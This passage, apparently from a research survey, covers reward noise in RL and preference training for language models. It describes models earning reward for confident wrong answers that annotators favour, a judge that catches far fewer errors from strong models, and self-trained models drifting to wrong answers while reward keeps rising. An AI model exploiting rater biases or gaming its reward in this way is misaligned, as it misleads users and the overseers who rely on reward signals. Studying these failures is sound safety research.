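It is uncertain whether longer training can overcome random errors. *Rate or Fate?* predicts that errors slow learning but don't change the final accuracy, as long as J is positive. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this on small Qwen models and found that the accuracy gap persisted even with much more computation. Gupta and Joshi suggest that a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which the prediction leaves out, can also lower the final accuracy.

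### Without an environment reward

A Pac-Man learner that follows bad advice eventually loses games, and its Q-values then provide evidence that the advisor is inaccurate. A language model trained only on preferences gets no such evidence about its annotators. If they consistently prefer confident answers to accurate ones, the model earns more reward for a confident wrong answer than for an accurate one, and nothing in the preference data reveals the error.

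RGPO compares annotators with one another, so it misses any error that most of them share. Adding automated judges may not help much. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the verdicts of nine leading language models carried about as much information as two independent votes. RE-PO compares annotators with the model, which may have learned the shared error from them. Both approaches also need a mostly reliable starting point, since reversing every preference and every annotator's reliability would fit the data equally well.

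The remaining option is to use a trusted subset, as Sumyk and Kosovan do with their calibration tasks, but they warn that error rates measured before training can drift. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one.

Checking even a few cases during training can help if they are well chosen. Models trained on their own majority answer, with no outside check, can gradually come to agree on wrong answers. In one such run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward itself kept rising. In another study, verified labels for 20% of the problems prevented this kind of collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.
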